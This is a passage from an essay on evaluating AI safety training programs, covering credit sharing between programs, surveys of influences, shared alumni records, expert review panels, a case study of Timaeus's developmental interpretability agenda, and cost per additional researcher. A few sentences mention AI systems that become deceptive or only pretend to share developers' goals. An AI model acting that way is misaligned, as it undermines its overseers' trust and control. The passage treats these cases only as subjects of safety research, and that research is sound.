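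That answer works, but it removes most of the difference between the methods. Once everyone else's choices are fixed, only one contributor is left to evaluate, and as Sempere notes, the Shapley value for a single contributor is the ordinary counterfactual. A third commenter argued that other funders' choices are rarely fixed, because large funders respond to each other year after year. This is a good reason for funders to plan together, but it doesn't change what would happen if one of them stopped paying for a program and the others carried on as before.

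Each contributor's share also depends on whom the evaluator counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the evaluator counts the government as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people. If the evaluator instead counts ten government agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000 for the same work. Similarly, a fellowship's share could shrink if the evaluator listed its mentors, its funder and its office as separate contributors. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of contributors before they see the results.

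Some ways of dividing credit also give a share to employers. If three equally qualified applicants want one research post, the employer could fill it just as well if any one of them had not applied. In Sempere's calculation, the employer gets 75% of the credit for the work and each applicant gets about 8%. A program that trained the successful applicant might reasonably claim part of that 8%, but not credit for all the work.

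Estimating the chances is harder than doing the arithmetic. Two programs require four estimates (neither, A alone, B alone and both), three require eight, and nine require 512. Each is an estimate of what would have happened with that combination of programs, which is hard to know even for a single program. Clay's most common pairs had only 13 people each, far too few to measure how much the second program added. For now, a Shapley value for most pairs of real programs would depend mainly on the evaluator's assumptions.

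### Deciding whether to keep one program

A funder that has already paid for both programs can use Shapley values to divide the credit between them in a report. A commenter on *How do inspired contributions and externalized costs factor* who usually distrusts Shapley values thought that assigning credit was exactly the right use for them.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to whether to renew one program while the other continues. In both cases above, it credits each program with 20 leads per 100 people, but closing one would lose 10 leads in the first case and 40 in the second. A funder who needed a program to create at least 15 leads to justify its cost should close one program in the first case and keep both in the second.

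The loss from removing one program can also mislead if funders make several decisions at once. Suppose either program alone gives 0.4, and a different funder pays for each. Each funder sees that its own program adds only ten leads, and both withdraw. The field loses 40 leads rather than 20, because each funder's estimate assumed the other program would stay open. If they had talked first, they could have closed one program and lost only ten.

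If the programs work only in combination, closing either one leaves the other with no effect, so the funders should keep both or close both. In general, the funders should estimate how many leads there would be under each set of programs they might support and compare those totals, which doesn't require dividing the credit.

### Asking people what influenced them

Estimates of this kind are scarce, so funders have asked people to divide the credit themselves. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran an unusually long survey to do this in autumn 2020. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) and related posts describe the method and results. The funder invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers expected to do valuable work, mostly on reducing risks to humanity's long-term future. It offered each person $200, and 217 responded. The team had estimated that the survey would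 take two hours, but Rose later guessed that the typical respondent needed about three.

Respondents first described in their own words what had increased the good they expected to do, then named the four most important factors. Rose counted the 867 factors they named and calculated each one's share of the total. This gave each person's top four equal weight, so a fellowship that changed someone's whole career counted the same as a helpful book in fourth place. If an answer covered two contributors, Rose usually gave each half a mention. Examples include an adviser at 80,000 Hours and the organisation itself, and two organisations that ran a workshop together.

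Later in the survey, respondents rated 34 organisations, publications and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" was worth one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Four ratings of "helped" therefore outweighed one of "helped a lot", but they would not have if "helped a lot" had been worth 15 points.

Among the listed influences, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, publications 20–30% and discussion groups 10–20%. The question about the top four factors also covered specific people, such as friends, colleagues and mentors, who got roughly 30%, compared with 40% for organisations. An evaluation that divides all the credit among programs gives these people's share to the programs.

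The answers also depended on the question format. Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% contradicted themselves. They named an organisation or publication among their top four factors, but when they saw a list, they ranked something they hadn't named above it. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, but Rose suspected it may also lead them to answer whether they *like* an organisation instead of whether it influenced them. Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached.

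Memory is another problem. Rose estimated that people often took two to four years from first hearing about these ideas to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them for the survey. Most of the influences respondents described dated from about 2015 to 2018, so many were recalling decisions made several years earlier. Someone who now works on AI safety may remember an early workshop as a turning point because of what came later. The survey also covered mainly success stories, so it provided little evidence about programs that put people off.

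The funder repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. According to Bergal, who works on its grants for developing talent, 60% listed among their top four influences at least one program or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people (2%) named MATS, but the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small.

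Each person could name several influences, so the percentages for different programs can add up to more than 100% and aren't shares of the credit. The 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of respondents would have had other careers without the funder's grants. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of work, and that people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking.

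A 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours suggests how much the choice of respondents can matter. The organisation recruited respondents through its own newsletter, podcast and website, and wrote directly to people it had already recorded as successes. In the results, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the biggest influence on their careers and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced them, so both organisations could have claimed many of the same people. The gap between 61% and 20% isn't a measure of bias, because the two surveys asked different questions, but a program that surveys its own followers should expect answers that favour it.

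Programs could get better answers by asking people at the end of each fellowship, before they start the next one. An outside organisation could send the questions, asking first without a list and then with one in random order. The answers would still be opinions about what would have happened otherwise, but people would be describing recent events.

### When one program leads to the next

An early program may contribute partly by helping people get into a later one. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that she applied to what is now ERA because someone in her university group suggested it. She then did the GovAI fellowship, which she found even more helpful. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, said that members of Harvard's AI safety group reminded him to apply for things, which made him "a lot more likely to end up doing REMIX", a research bootcamp.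 Bergal chose these stories to illustrate successes, so we can't use them to estimate how common this is.

Suppose 100 people attend program A, which raises their chance of attending program B from 10% to 40%. With neither program, 5% would become leads. A adds two percentage points directly, and B adds 20 points for anyone who attends it. A's total effect is:

0.02 + (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.20 = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08

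Program A therefore creates eight additional leads per 100 people, six of them through program B. An evaluator who compared people with the same record of attending B would find only the two leads that A creates directly and miss the six that come through B.

Comparing only B's own fellows could be even more misleading. Those who got in without A's help may have been unusually strong applicants. They might then become leads more often than the fellows who came through A, which would make A look harmful.

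B has an equally good claim to eight leads, because without it only seven of the 100 would become leads instead of 15. But with neither program there would have been five leads, so the two programs together created ten, not 16. Each program's Shapley value is ½(7 − 5) + ½(15 − 7) = 5.

This calculation assumes B has room for everyone. If B has a fixed number of places, the 30 extra people from A take places from 30 other applicants. If those applicants would have benefited just as much, this is displacement, and the six leads who came through B are no net gain for the field, so A's contribution falls to the two direct leads. It would be larger if A's alumni benefited more from B than the people they displaced would have, or if better applicants persuaded B's funders to pay for more places.

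Clay's data show that people move from one program to another but not whether the first program helped them do so. Someone good enough for SPAR might have got into MATS without it. To find out, an evaluator could compare how often people just above and just below SPAR's admission cutoff later get into MATS. Comparing how often the same two groups become leads could measure SPAR's total effect, including any effect through MATS, without dividing credit between the programs.

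### What a shared alumni record should hold

Programs can do this only if they can follow the same person from one application to the next. A shared record should contain:

- one identifier per person, which all the programs use, so that nobody counts as two leads
- every application, with its date, score and first-round decision, including rejections
- the programs the person attended, with dates, weekly hours and mentors
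- later grants and jobs, with dates
- whether the person passed the test for an independent lead at first admission, after 18 months and after three years, with the evidence
- the person's own account of what influenced them, with the date and the exact question

Records of rejections matter as much as records of acceptances, because evaluators can use them to find applicants who were nearly accepted and see which other programs those people attended. Dates are essential for telling whether a grant helped someone get into a fellowship or the fellowship helped them get the grant.

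Kairos (2026), the organisation that now runs SPAR, is building a database of program participants and job applicants, called the Talent Commons, that could become such a record. Several organisations in the United States are piloting it. People can view everything in their profile, add to it or opt out at any time. Kairos mainly wants to help employers and programs find candidates, but it also hopes to use the database for joint applications and to track programs' effects.

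Kairos, for example, found around 80 people who had taken full-time AI safety jobs after its programs, and believes that a large fraction of these outcomes were mainly due to its work. Its reasons include surveys before and after its programs, and the fact that many of these people had had no contact with other organisations' programs. A shared record could confirm that they hadn't attended or applied to another program, but it couldn't rule out the influence of a friend, a book or a determination to enter the field that they already had when they applied.

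A hiring database also has drawbacks for evaluation. If employers can see mentors' ratings, mentors have a reason to inflate them. Being easy to find in the database may itself help people get jobs, which would make programs that use it look better than those that don't. It would be safer to store scores and other evaluation data separately, hidden from employers, and to give outside evaluators access with names replaced by pseudonyms.

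People who opt out could distort the results too. Those who have left AI safety have little reason to keep a profile, and established leads may not want recruiters to contact them. Each program should publish how many of its alumni are missing from the record, so that evaluators can calculate bounds as they would for a survey with missing answers.

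## Judging the research agendas that leads create

Even a complete alumni record can't show whether anyone's research is worth doing. Suppose ten leads all pursue the same idea, which has a 10% chance of being right. If it is wrong, all ten fail. One lead with an idea that has a 30% chance of being right could easily be worth more than all of them.

Ten teams pursuing different ideas would be better than ten pursuing the same one. If each idea had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. With a 2% chance each, it would be only 18%, so ten weak agendas can be worth less than one strong one even if they don't overlap. Duplicates have some value, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, but the tenth team adds far less than the second. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI safety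 research already clusters around a few ideas, partly because its funders and researchers often live and work close together.

### What reviewers should judge

Nobody knows these probabilities for real agendas, so an evaluator has to ask experts about things they can assess:

| Criterion | Question for reviewers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | If the agenda succeeded, how much would it reduce risk? | Written steps from a result to somebody building or using AI differently |
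| Novelty | Is anyone already asking these questions? | The closest existing work, including work outside AI safety |
| Tractability | Could a small team make progress within two years? | First experiments, known obstacles, data and computing needs |
| Results so far | What do we know now that we didn't before? | Papers, proofs, code, and predictions that failed |
| Outside uptake | Who uses the ideas without a personal reason to? | Work by people who share no employer, co-author or program with the lead |
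| Willingness to drop what failed | What has the lead given up, and why? | Earlier plans compared with later ones |

Reviewers should score each criterion separately, because a total can hide a fatal weakness. For example, an agenda with excellent results could get a high total even if the problem it addresses is unimportant. A new agenda will have few results and little uptake, so reviewers need a "too early to tell" option that doesn't count as a low score.

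People inside a small field can easily misjudge novelty. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to AI safety often reinvent existing methods. But Refine's standard of radical difference could exclude a useful agenda because it applies an established theory to a new question.

Uptake can also be misleading, because an agenda can be popular in one office and unknown everywhere else. According to the AI professor David Krueger, one reason safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

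Citations are a poor substitute for reading the work, especially when it is new. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had. The most novel papers were more likely than others to eventually be among the top 1% most cited, but less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. A citation also counts the same whether the citing paper uses an idea or criticizes it.

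### Running the panel

A panel could work like this:

1. *Write the rubric.* Before anyone reads an agenda, the organisers describe what a score of 1, 3 and 5 means on each criterion.
2. *Collect short dossiers.* Each lead uses the same number of pages to explain the problem, the results, what they have abandoned and what would make them abandon the rest. The organisers mix in agendas from leads who never attended the program.
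3. *Choose reviewers who disagree.* Of six reviewers, two might work in the agenda's own tradition, two in a rival one, and two outside AI safety. Co-authors, mentors and advisers can't take part.
4. *Hide affiliations.* The organisers remove names, employers and programs. In a small field reviewers will often guess the author, so they record their guess, and the organisers check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores.
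5. *Score alone.* Each reviewer submits scores and written reasons before seeing anyone else's.
6. *Discuss, then score again.* The organisers keep both sets of scores, so readers can see whether a confident reviewer changed everyone's mind.
7. *Publish the disagreement.* The report gives every score and the best argument on each side.
8. *Repeat after two years.* Some reviewers return and others are new. They compare the results with the first dossier and with what the first panel expected.

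The agendas from outside the program give funders a comparison. Without one, funders couldn't tell whether an average score of 3.5 was due to unusually good leads or generous reviewers.

Parts of this procedure already exist. The new Alignment Journal plans to recruit reviewers from across the research community, keep them anonymous during review, and publish their names by default when it accepts a paper. It will favor conceptual and theoretical work at first, according to its announcement. It is now selecting papers and inviting their authors to submit them, according to a notice among Murfet's posts. Journals judge finished papers, though, and a panel would also have to judge whether the papers together form a plan.

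Filling a panel with the organisers' acquaintances would defeat its purpose, because they are likely to share the organisers' assumptions. The main objection to recruiting strangers instead is the time it takes. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for his own research team, told Transformer that people he already knows are much easier to vet. Choosing acquaintances may be reasonable for a small team that needs to hire quickly.

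### How much reviewers agree

Research funders have found that reviewers often disagree. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. The agency had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included some bad applications. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed little more than these reviewers did.

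More reviewers can reduce random error. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the averages from two separate panels of *k* reviewers should have a correlation of:

R = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

With *r* = 0.2, this gives 0.6 for panels of six and 0.8 for panels of 16. Six reviewers are therefore enough to separate very good agendas from very bad ones, but not to rank the ones in the middle.

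Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't help when the reviewers disagree for good reasons. Six scores of 3 have the same average as three 5s and three 1s. In the first case, everyone thinks the agenda is mediocre. In the second, half the panel thinks it is excellent and half thinks it rests on a mistake. A funder who wants a portfolio of bold ideas might prefer the second agenda.

### Developmental interpretability from 2023 to 2026

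The agenda of Timaeus, whose co-founder Jesse Hoogland attended MATS, has a public record long enough for a panel to judge. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Most interpretability researchers try to understand a network after training. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed studying how a network's structure forms during training, much as embryologists study how an organism develops.

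Their working hypothesis was that enough of this structure appears in *phase transitions*, or sudden changes during training, that researchers could organise the whole study of networks around these transitions. They wanted to detect these changes and find the parameters involved. Ideally, developers could then intervene before a network became deceptive, or stop training it.

They took their main tool from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters. Near a trained network, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a network with only two parameters, *u* and *v*, there are two simple cases:

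- If the loss is *u*² + *v*², both parameters matter. The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², one parameter can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and nothing changes. The settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

A change in λ during training can therefore reveal a change in the network's structure even when the loss barely moves.

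The proposal also listed four ways the agenda could fail. Phase transitions might be too infrequent to matter, too frequent to study, too large to analyse in parts, or too isolated to explain the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues planned six months of checks on whether the idea was viable, so a panel would have more to test than it would with most agendas.

By February 2024, Timaeus had found stages in the training of two small networks, with 3 million and 50,000 parameters, that didn't show up in the loss. Because the changes weren't always fast, it began calling them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. On the funding site Manifund, Hoogland reviewed each of the original goals and reported that one step, sorting the parameters involved in each transition by their role, was still undone.

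A panel should give Timaeus credit for correcting the claim in public, but the correction also weakened the case for the agenda. In a comment on the 2023 proposal, johnswentworth had argued that phase transitions matter for safety because they are sudden. If a network changes slowly, people can see where its behaviour is heading. Slow stages may still help researchers understand networks, but detecting them is less urgent.

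In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it could estimate λ in models with billions of parameters. It also used the theory to explain a puzzling result in small networks trained on regression problems. Networks trained on few problems memorised them, while networks trained on many learned a general rule. Those trained on an intermediate number learned the general rule first and memorised the problems later. Estimates of λ showed that the memorised solution became more complex as the number of problems grew, which suggests that the networks were trading accuracy against complexity, as the theory predicts.

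Timaeus also planned to finish two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April 2025. The first would use the theory to tell whether a model had memorised test answers, and the second would work out how far a thief could compress a stolen model. Timaeus hoped to demonstrate safety improvements in the most advanced models within 6 to 12 months. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists a later paper on compression by Timaeus researchers and others, which is relevant to the second project. A panel should count the paper as a research result, but not as a safety improvement unless somebody used it to protect a model.

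**Outside uptake.** Shallow Review lists 12 outputs under this heading, seven of them written without Hoogland or Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who directed research at Timaeus. But the list covers all research on how networks learn, and several of the seven appear to have little to do with singular learning theory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at more than a dozen institutions, is a stronger sign of uptake. It treats developmental interpretability as one of six main directions in its field and explains λ in an appendix.

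Other papers apply the theory to new questions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) concerns networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that systems learning by trial and error will move in stages from simple, poor strategies to complex, better ones. A panel would have to check each paper's authors for links to Timaeus before counting the paper as outside uptake.

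*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports estimates of λ below the values its author expected from theory. The paper suggests an explanation consistent with the theory, but an explanation found after the fact is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

The most informative outside test comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they studied how Pythia-1B, a public language model, learned to match brackets. They first altered the outputs of individual parts of the model to find which ones do this, then measured how tightly the data constrained each of the model's 144 components at 154 points during training. If singular learning theory can locate mechanisms,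 a component should become more constrained as it becomes more important for matching brackets.

A simple measure of constraint changed along with importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51, but largely because the whole model was changing. Another measure, closer to λ, was more informative about individual components but didn't track the growth of a component already involved in matching brackets. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating λ, which randomly changes the parameters. In Pythia-1B, these changes were several times the size of the parameters and altered the model's predictions. Smaller changes kept the predictions intact but gave almost no information about the data.

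Timaeus had said that its work on large models removed its main concerns about whether the method was practical. The new results cover one skill in one model, which learned it only partially, but they are a reason to reconsider that question.

**Criticism of the theory.** Joar Skalse, who had worked on a different explanation of why neural networks generalise, attended a workshop on the theory and was unconvinced. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he argued that a solution with a low λ isn't necessarily simple, and described a model that he said would be biased towards a complicated curve over a simple one. Murfet wasn't sure about this example but agreed that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how hard a function is to represent in a given model, not how simple it is in general, which Skalse called a good clarification of his point. Skalse also thought the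 theory might explain sudden changes during training, so his criticism counts more against the theory's broader ambitions than against developmental interpretability.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a different criticism of singular learning theory (SLT), which is that it becomes exact with unlimited data, but its errors for a large network could be enormous with any realistic amount of data.

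Vanessa Kosoy, who works on another mathematical approach to alignment, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field. She thought it was missing two pieces, including an account of how the theory's idealised learner relates to how people actually train networks. Skalse had explicitly dismissed that problem because he thought the two behave similarly. Averaging their scores would hide a disagreement that researchers could investigate.

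By 2026, a panel could compare the four ways to fail with the evidence:

| Possible failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too infrequent | Timaeus found stages in small networks, but Ji and colleagues found that Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually |
| Too frequent | A small language model went through five stages, few enough to study |
| Too large | Timaeus could track individual components in small models, but much of the change in Pythia-1B affected the whole model |
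| Too isolated | Mostly open; in 2024 Timaeus listed connecting the structures it found as a goal for its next tools |

Reviewers could reasonably score this agenda high on novelty, results and willingness to correct mistakes, and lower on its demonstrated value for safety. For the second review, they should ask for a forecast of a transition, because finding stages in a completed training run doesn't show whether researchers could have predicted them. Mikhail Samin asked in 2023 whether researchers would be able to see a transition coming. Murfet said that λ seemed to reveal a transition earlier than the loss did, but he didn't know whether that would be early enough.

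### What a count of founders would miss

A count of founders would have included Hoogland as one success in both 2023 and 2026, regardless of what the research found in between. It would not have reflected the change from sudden transitions to slower stages or the mixed results in Pythia-1B.

It would also have missed other people's contributions. The 2023 proposal had four authors and grew out of a meeting between alignment researchers and specialists in Watanabe's theory. Some of the first papers that Timaeus listed were mostly or entirely finished before it launched. Hoogland credits MATS with speeding up the agenda, not with creating it. In 2024, Timaeus reported that its bottleneck was senior researchers who could set directions, so having one founder hadn't solved the shortage of leads even within his own organisation.

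In 2026 the founders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to start Resolution, a nonprofit that combines several theoretical approaches to alignment. A coder who only counted organisations would now record two successes instead of one. Resolution's research directors choose their own directions but report to its head, Geoffrey Irving, so the coder would have to find out who now chooses the research questions for the work that began at Timaeus.

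Resolution's founders wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works in the most advanced systems. They also thought that singular learning theory could show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

Funding doesn't prove the agenda's value either. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The funder already knew part of the team, since Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists an earlier grant of $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive calls the new grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety. But the money supports several approaches and a plan to automate research, so the grant isn't a judgment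 on developmental interpretability alone.

### The dispute over early results

AFFINE's organisers think that demands for quick results steer some newcomers away from foundational work and towards easier problems that matter less. They argue that the field hasn't yet found a satisfactory way to state its central problems, so people who must produce visible results within months have to accept an existing framing, and they gain funding and status by doing so.

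Their 30 participants found it hard to ignore these incentives. When the organisers said they wouldn't judge anyone on output, participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell participants plainly that the goal was ambitious theory, not anything they could finish in a month.

The seminar's organisers wrote that the best measure of success would be how freely participants had learned to think. They couldn't measure this but believed they had achieved it. They also reported survey results, though they wrote that the numbers don't matter. On average, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar.

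These ratings can't show that the seminar worked. All five Refine participants would also have highly recommended their program, and none of them met its founder's target. A high score for changed understanding doesn't show that the new understanding is better, because someone who enthusiastically adopted a mistaken theory might give the same score. The rating of long-term productivity is a forecast, because participants gave it after one month.

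In the debate about how programs evaluate themselves, one commenter argued that there is probably no point in doing the work if you don't know what a good outcome is. Kidd replied that people who expect a catastrophe by default might want to fund many speculative projects, because they have more to gain than to lose. Kidd's argument is a reason to fund a varied group of programs, but it doesn't help a funder decide which to renew.

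Developmental interpretability supports arguments both for and against early evaluation. Its founders had an ambitious goal but still planned six months of checks, and early experiments quickly showed that some changes were less sudden than they had expected. AFFINE's organisers could reply that Timaeus could get quick results because it started with a mature theory from statistics, and that someone trying to invent a new framework might need years. This is a good argument for setting a later deadline, but it doesn't justify skipping evaluation.

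AFFINE could test its participants' thinking without asking for research results. On the first and last days, each person could write a page about what makes alignment hard, where they are least certain and what would change their mind. Graders from different research schools would then read each person's two pages, without knowing which came first, and choose the better one. If the seminar made no difference, they should choose the later page about half the time, and there would be only about a 5% chance that they would choose it for 20 or more of the 30 participants.

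Graders might recognise ideas that were popular at the seminar, and anyone who reads about alignment for a month will probably improve. Applicants who narrowly missed admission could write the same two pages to show how much of the improvement would have happened without the program. The dated pages would also show a later panel where each person's ideas started.

### When experts disagree about whether work helped

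Even a well-run panel can't settle some disputes about importance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to give answers that people rate highly. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique and cites Irving's early role in it as one of his qualifications. Barez and colleagues warn that RLHF isn't reliable against a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Some researchers think RLHF did harm overall, because it made AI products more useful and so sped up their development. Kidd used this disagreement to argue that evaluators need detailed technical knowledge and can't judge programs by simple counts.

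If an alumnus of a program had invented RLHF, reviewers would have to score it very high on results and outside uptake, even if it had made the world more dangerous and its wide use had increased the harm. The importance scale should therefore include negative numbers. If six reviewers gave RLHF +10 and four gave it −10, the average would be +2, which suggests a slightly useful technique, a view that none of the reviewers holds.

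Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms, is also disputed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided". Barez and colleagues are more favourable but warn that partly understanding a model could create false confidence and that the work takes resources from other approaches. Developmental interpretability is closely related, so a reviewer who shares Hendrycks's view might rate its importance low even if all of Timaeus's predictions came true.

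Organisers can ask reviewers separately whether the agenda would achieve its technical goal and whether achieving it would reduce risk. Later experiments can often settle the first question. When scoring the second, reviewers should state their assumptions, such as how soon they expect very powerful AI or whether they think safety techniques speed up its development. A funder can then give more weight to the reviewers whose assumptions it finds most plausible, and publish that choice with the result.

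## Working out the cost per lead

Once reviewers have judged the research, a funder still has to decide whether the leads were worth the money. The basic formula is short:

cost per additional lead = fully loaded cost ÷ additional leads

The fully loaded cost covers everything the program uses, including unpaid work. Without a comparison group, the estimate of additional leads would be based only on participants' opinions.

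### What to count as a cost

Stipends and computing are the easiest costs to find. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing come to $3.24 million. When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programs, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so these two items make up about two thirds of that cost.

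The $40,800 is a marginal cost, roughly what MATS would save by admitting one person fewer. It probably leaves out much of the spending on management and premises, which hardly changes with one more fellow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totaling about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by 200, about the number of fellows MATS was supporting each year, gives roughly $104,000 per fellow. But this figure is based on income rather than spending, and some of the money may have been for later cohorts. To work out the cost of one cohort, an evaluator would need to know what MATS spent on it.

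One organisation's accounts can also omit part of a program's funding. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 for the sixth and seventh programs, and its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records another $2,381,609 to a different organisation for the same programs. The second amount is 41% of the combined total and isn't among the gifts MATS lists for 2024.

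Smaller programs can be much cheaper. According to AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, each fellow costs around $20,500. Stipends make up 46% of that, accommodation 10%, research managers' salaries 9% and computing 2%. The published breakdown doesn't list a cost for mentors.

Mentors' time is the easiest cost to leave out of a budget, because mentors often volunteer. If each of MATS's roughly 100 mentors spent three hours a week on fellows for 12 weeks, they would spend 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. At an assumed $250 an hour, that time is worth $900,000. The true cost could be higher if senior researchers are as scarce as employers report, or lower if fellows do useful work on their mentors' projects.

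Fellows give up other work too. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 37% of scholars said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research, with or without a mentor. The value of what they would have discovered is part of the program's cost to the field, and evaluators should not add the stipend to it. If someone gives up work worth $30,000 and receives a $15,000 stipend, the cost is $30,000, not $45,000, because the stipend only moves half of the loss from the fellow to the funder.

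Unpaid staff are another hidden cost. The organisers of AI Safety Camp reported that they had received no income for running the ninth edition, which had 150 participants. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, reported spending $189,000 on the tenth, including $110,000 to pay three organisers. If they had worked unpaid again, the recorded spending would have been only $79,000 for the same work.

People also need funding between the end of a program and the day they pass the test for a lead. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the funded extension. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists $2,321,550 for the extension projects of a single cohort, winter 2024–25. If the evaluator counts leads three years after admission, the cost should include extension funding and later grants to alumni.

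Near misses also win grants and attend other programs, though, and the evaluator should subtract what they use. The full formula is therefore:

cost per additional lead = (resources used with the program − resources used without it) ÷ (leads with the program − leads without it)

### From $500,000 to $5 million

Suppose a program has a fully loaded cost of $6 million and 120 fellows. Three years later, 12 of them are independent leads, so the cost per observed lead is $6 million divided by 12, or $500,000.

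A comparison with near misses then suggests that the program raised the share who became leads by four percentage points, from 6% to 10%. That makes 4.8 additional leads at $1.25 million each. But the evaluators think the effect could be anywhere from one point to seven:

| Effect of the program | Additional leads | Cost per additional lead | Additional leads per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 | $5 million | 0.2 |
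| 4 points | 4.8 | $1.25 million | 0.8 |
| 7 points | 8.4 | about $710,000 | 1.4 |

The highest cost per lead is seven times the lowest because the effect could be anywhere from one point to seven. The program, its budget and its alumni are the same in every row. Mistakes about costs can be serious, but they usually matter less. If the evaluators had overlooked $3 million of mentors' time and later grants, the middle estimate would rise from $1.25 million to about $1.9 million.

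A range of one to seven percentage points is also optimistic for a single cohort. If the evaluators compared 120 fellows with 120 equally promising near misses and found rates of 10% and 6%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +11 points. Narrowing the interval to one to seven points would take about 625 people in each group, or more than five cohorts of this size.

When the interval includes zero, the cost per lead isn't meaningful, because it is infinite at zero leads and negative below that. A reader could mistake a large negative cost for a good result. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting leads per $1 million instead, which here would be 0.8, with an interval from about −0.6 to 2.2.

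Averaging the prices in the table can also give the wrong figure. If effects of one, four and seven points are equally likely, the three prices average about $2.3 million. But the expected number of additional leads is still 4.8, so $1.25 million is the right figure for a funder who wants as many leads as possible.

A funder deciding whether to enlarge a program needs to know the cost and effect of the extra places rather than the program's average. At Kidd's figure, ten more MATS places would cost $408,000. If each place raised a person's chance of becoming a lead by four percentage points, the ten would produce 0.4 additional leads, at about $1 million per lead. If the increase were only two points, each additional lead would cost about $2 million.

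People disagree about how good the extra fellows are. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, who compared the value of various things a donor could buy. In the 50 usable responses, the median value of one more technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS was $125,000, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. A commenter who worked at MATS pointed out that this was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort at the time.

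Another commenter objected that the survey asked about a typical graduate, while the last person admitted is usually weaker. Most scholars had also spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field before MATS, often through institutions funded by others. The MATS commenter replied that mentors choose by very different criteria, so applicants don't form a single ranking from best to worst, and that an extra place sometimes lets MATS support another mentor. The sixth cohort was larger than earlier ones and, according to mentors' feedback, more skilled.

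Even if the last fellow is as good as the rest, an extra place in a program may not produce a researcher the field would otherwise have lacked. If only one extra place in five did, the program would pay about as much for each additional researcher as the survey's respondents thought one was worth.

### Deducting the same thing twice

Cautious evaluators can make a program look too expensive. For example, if half of the leads in the invented program had also attended another fellowship, an evaluator might think it fair to halve the 4.8 additional leads and report 2.4, at $2.5 million each.

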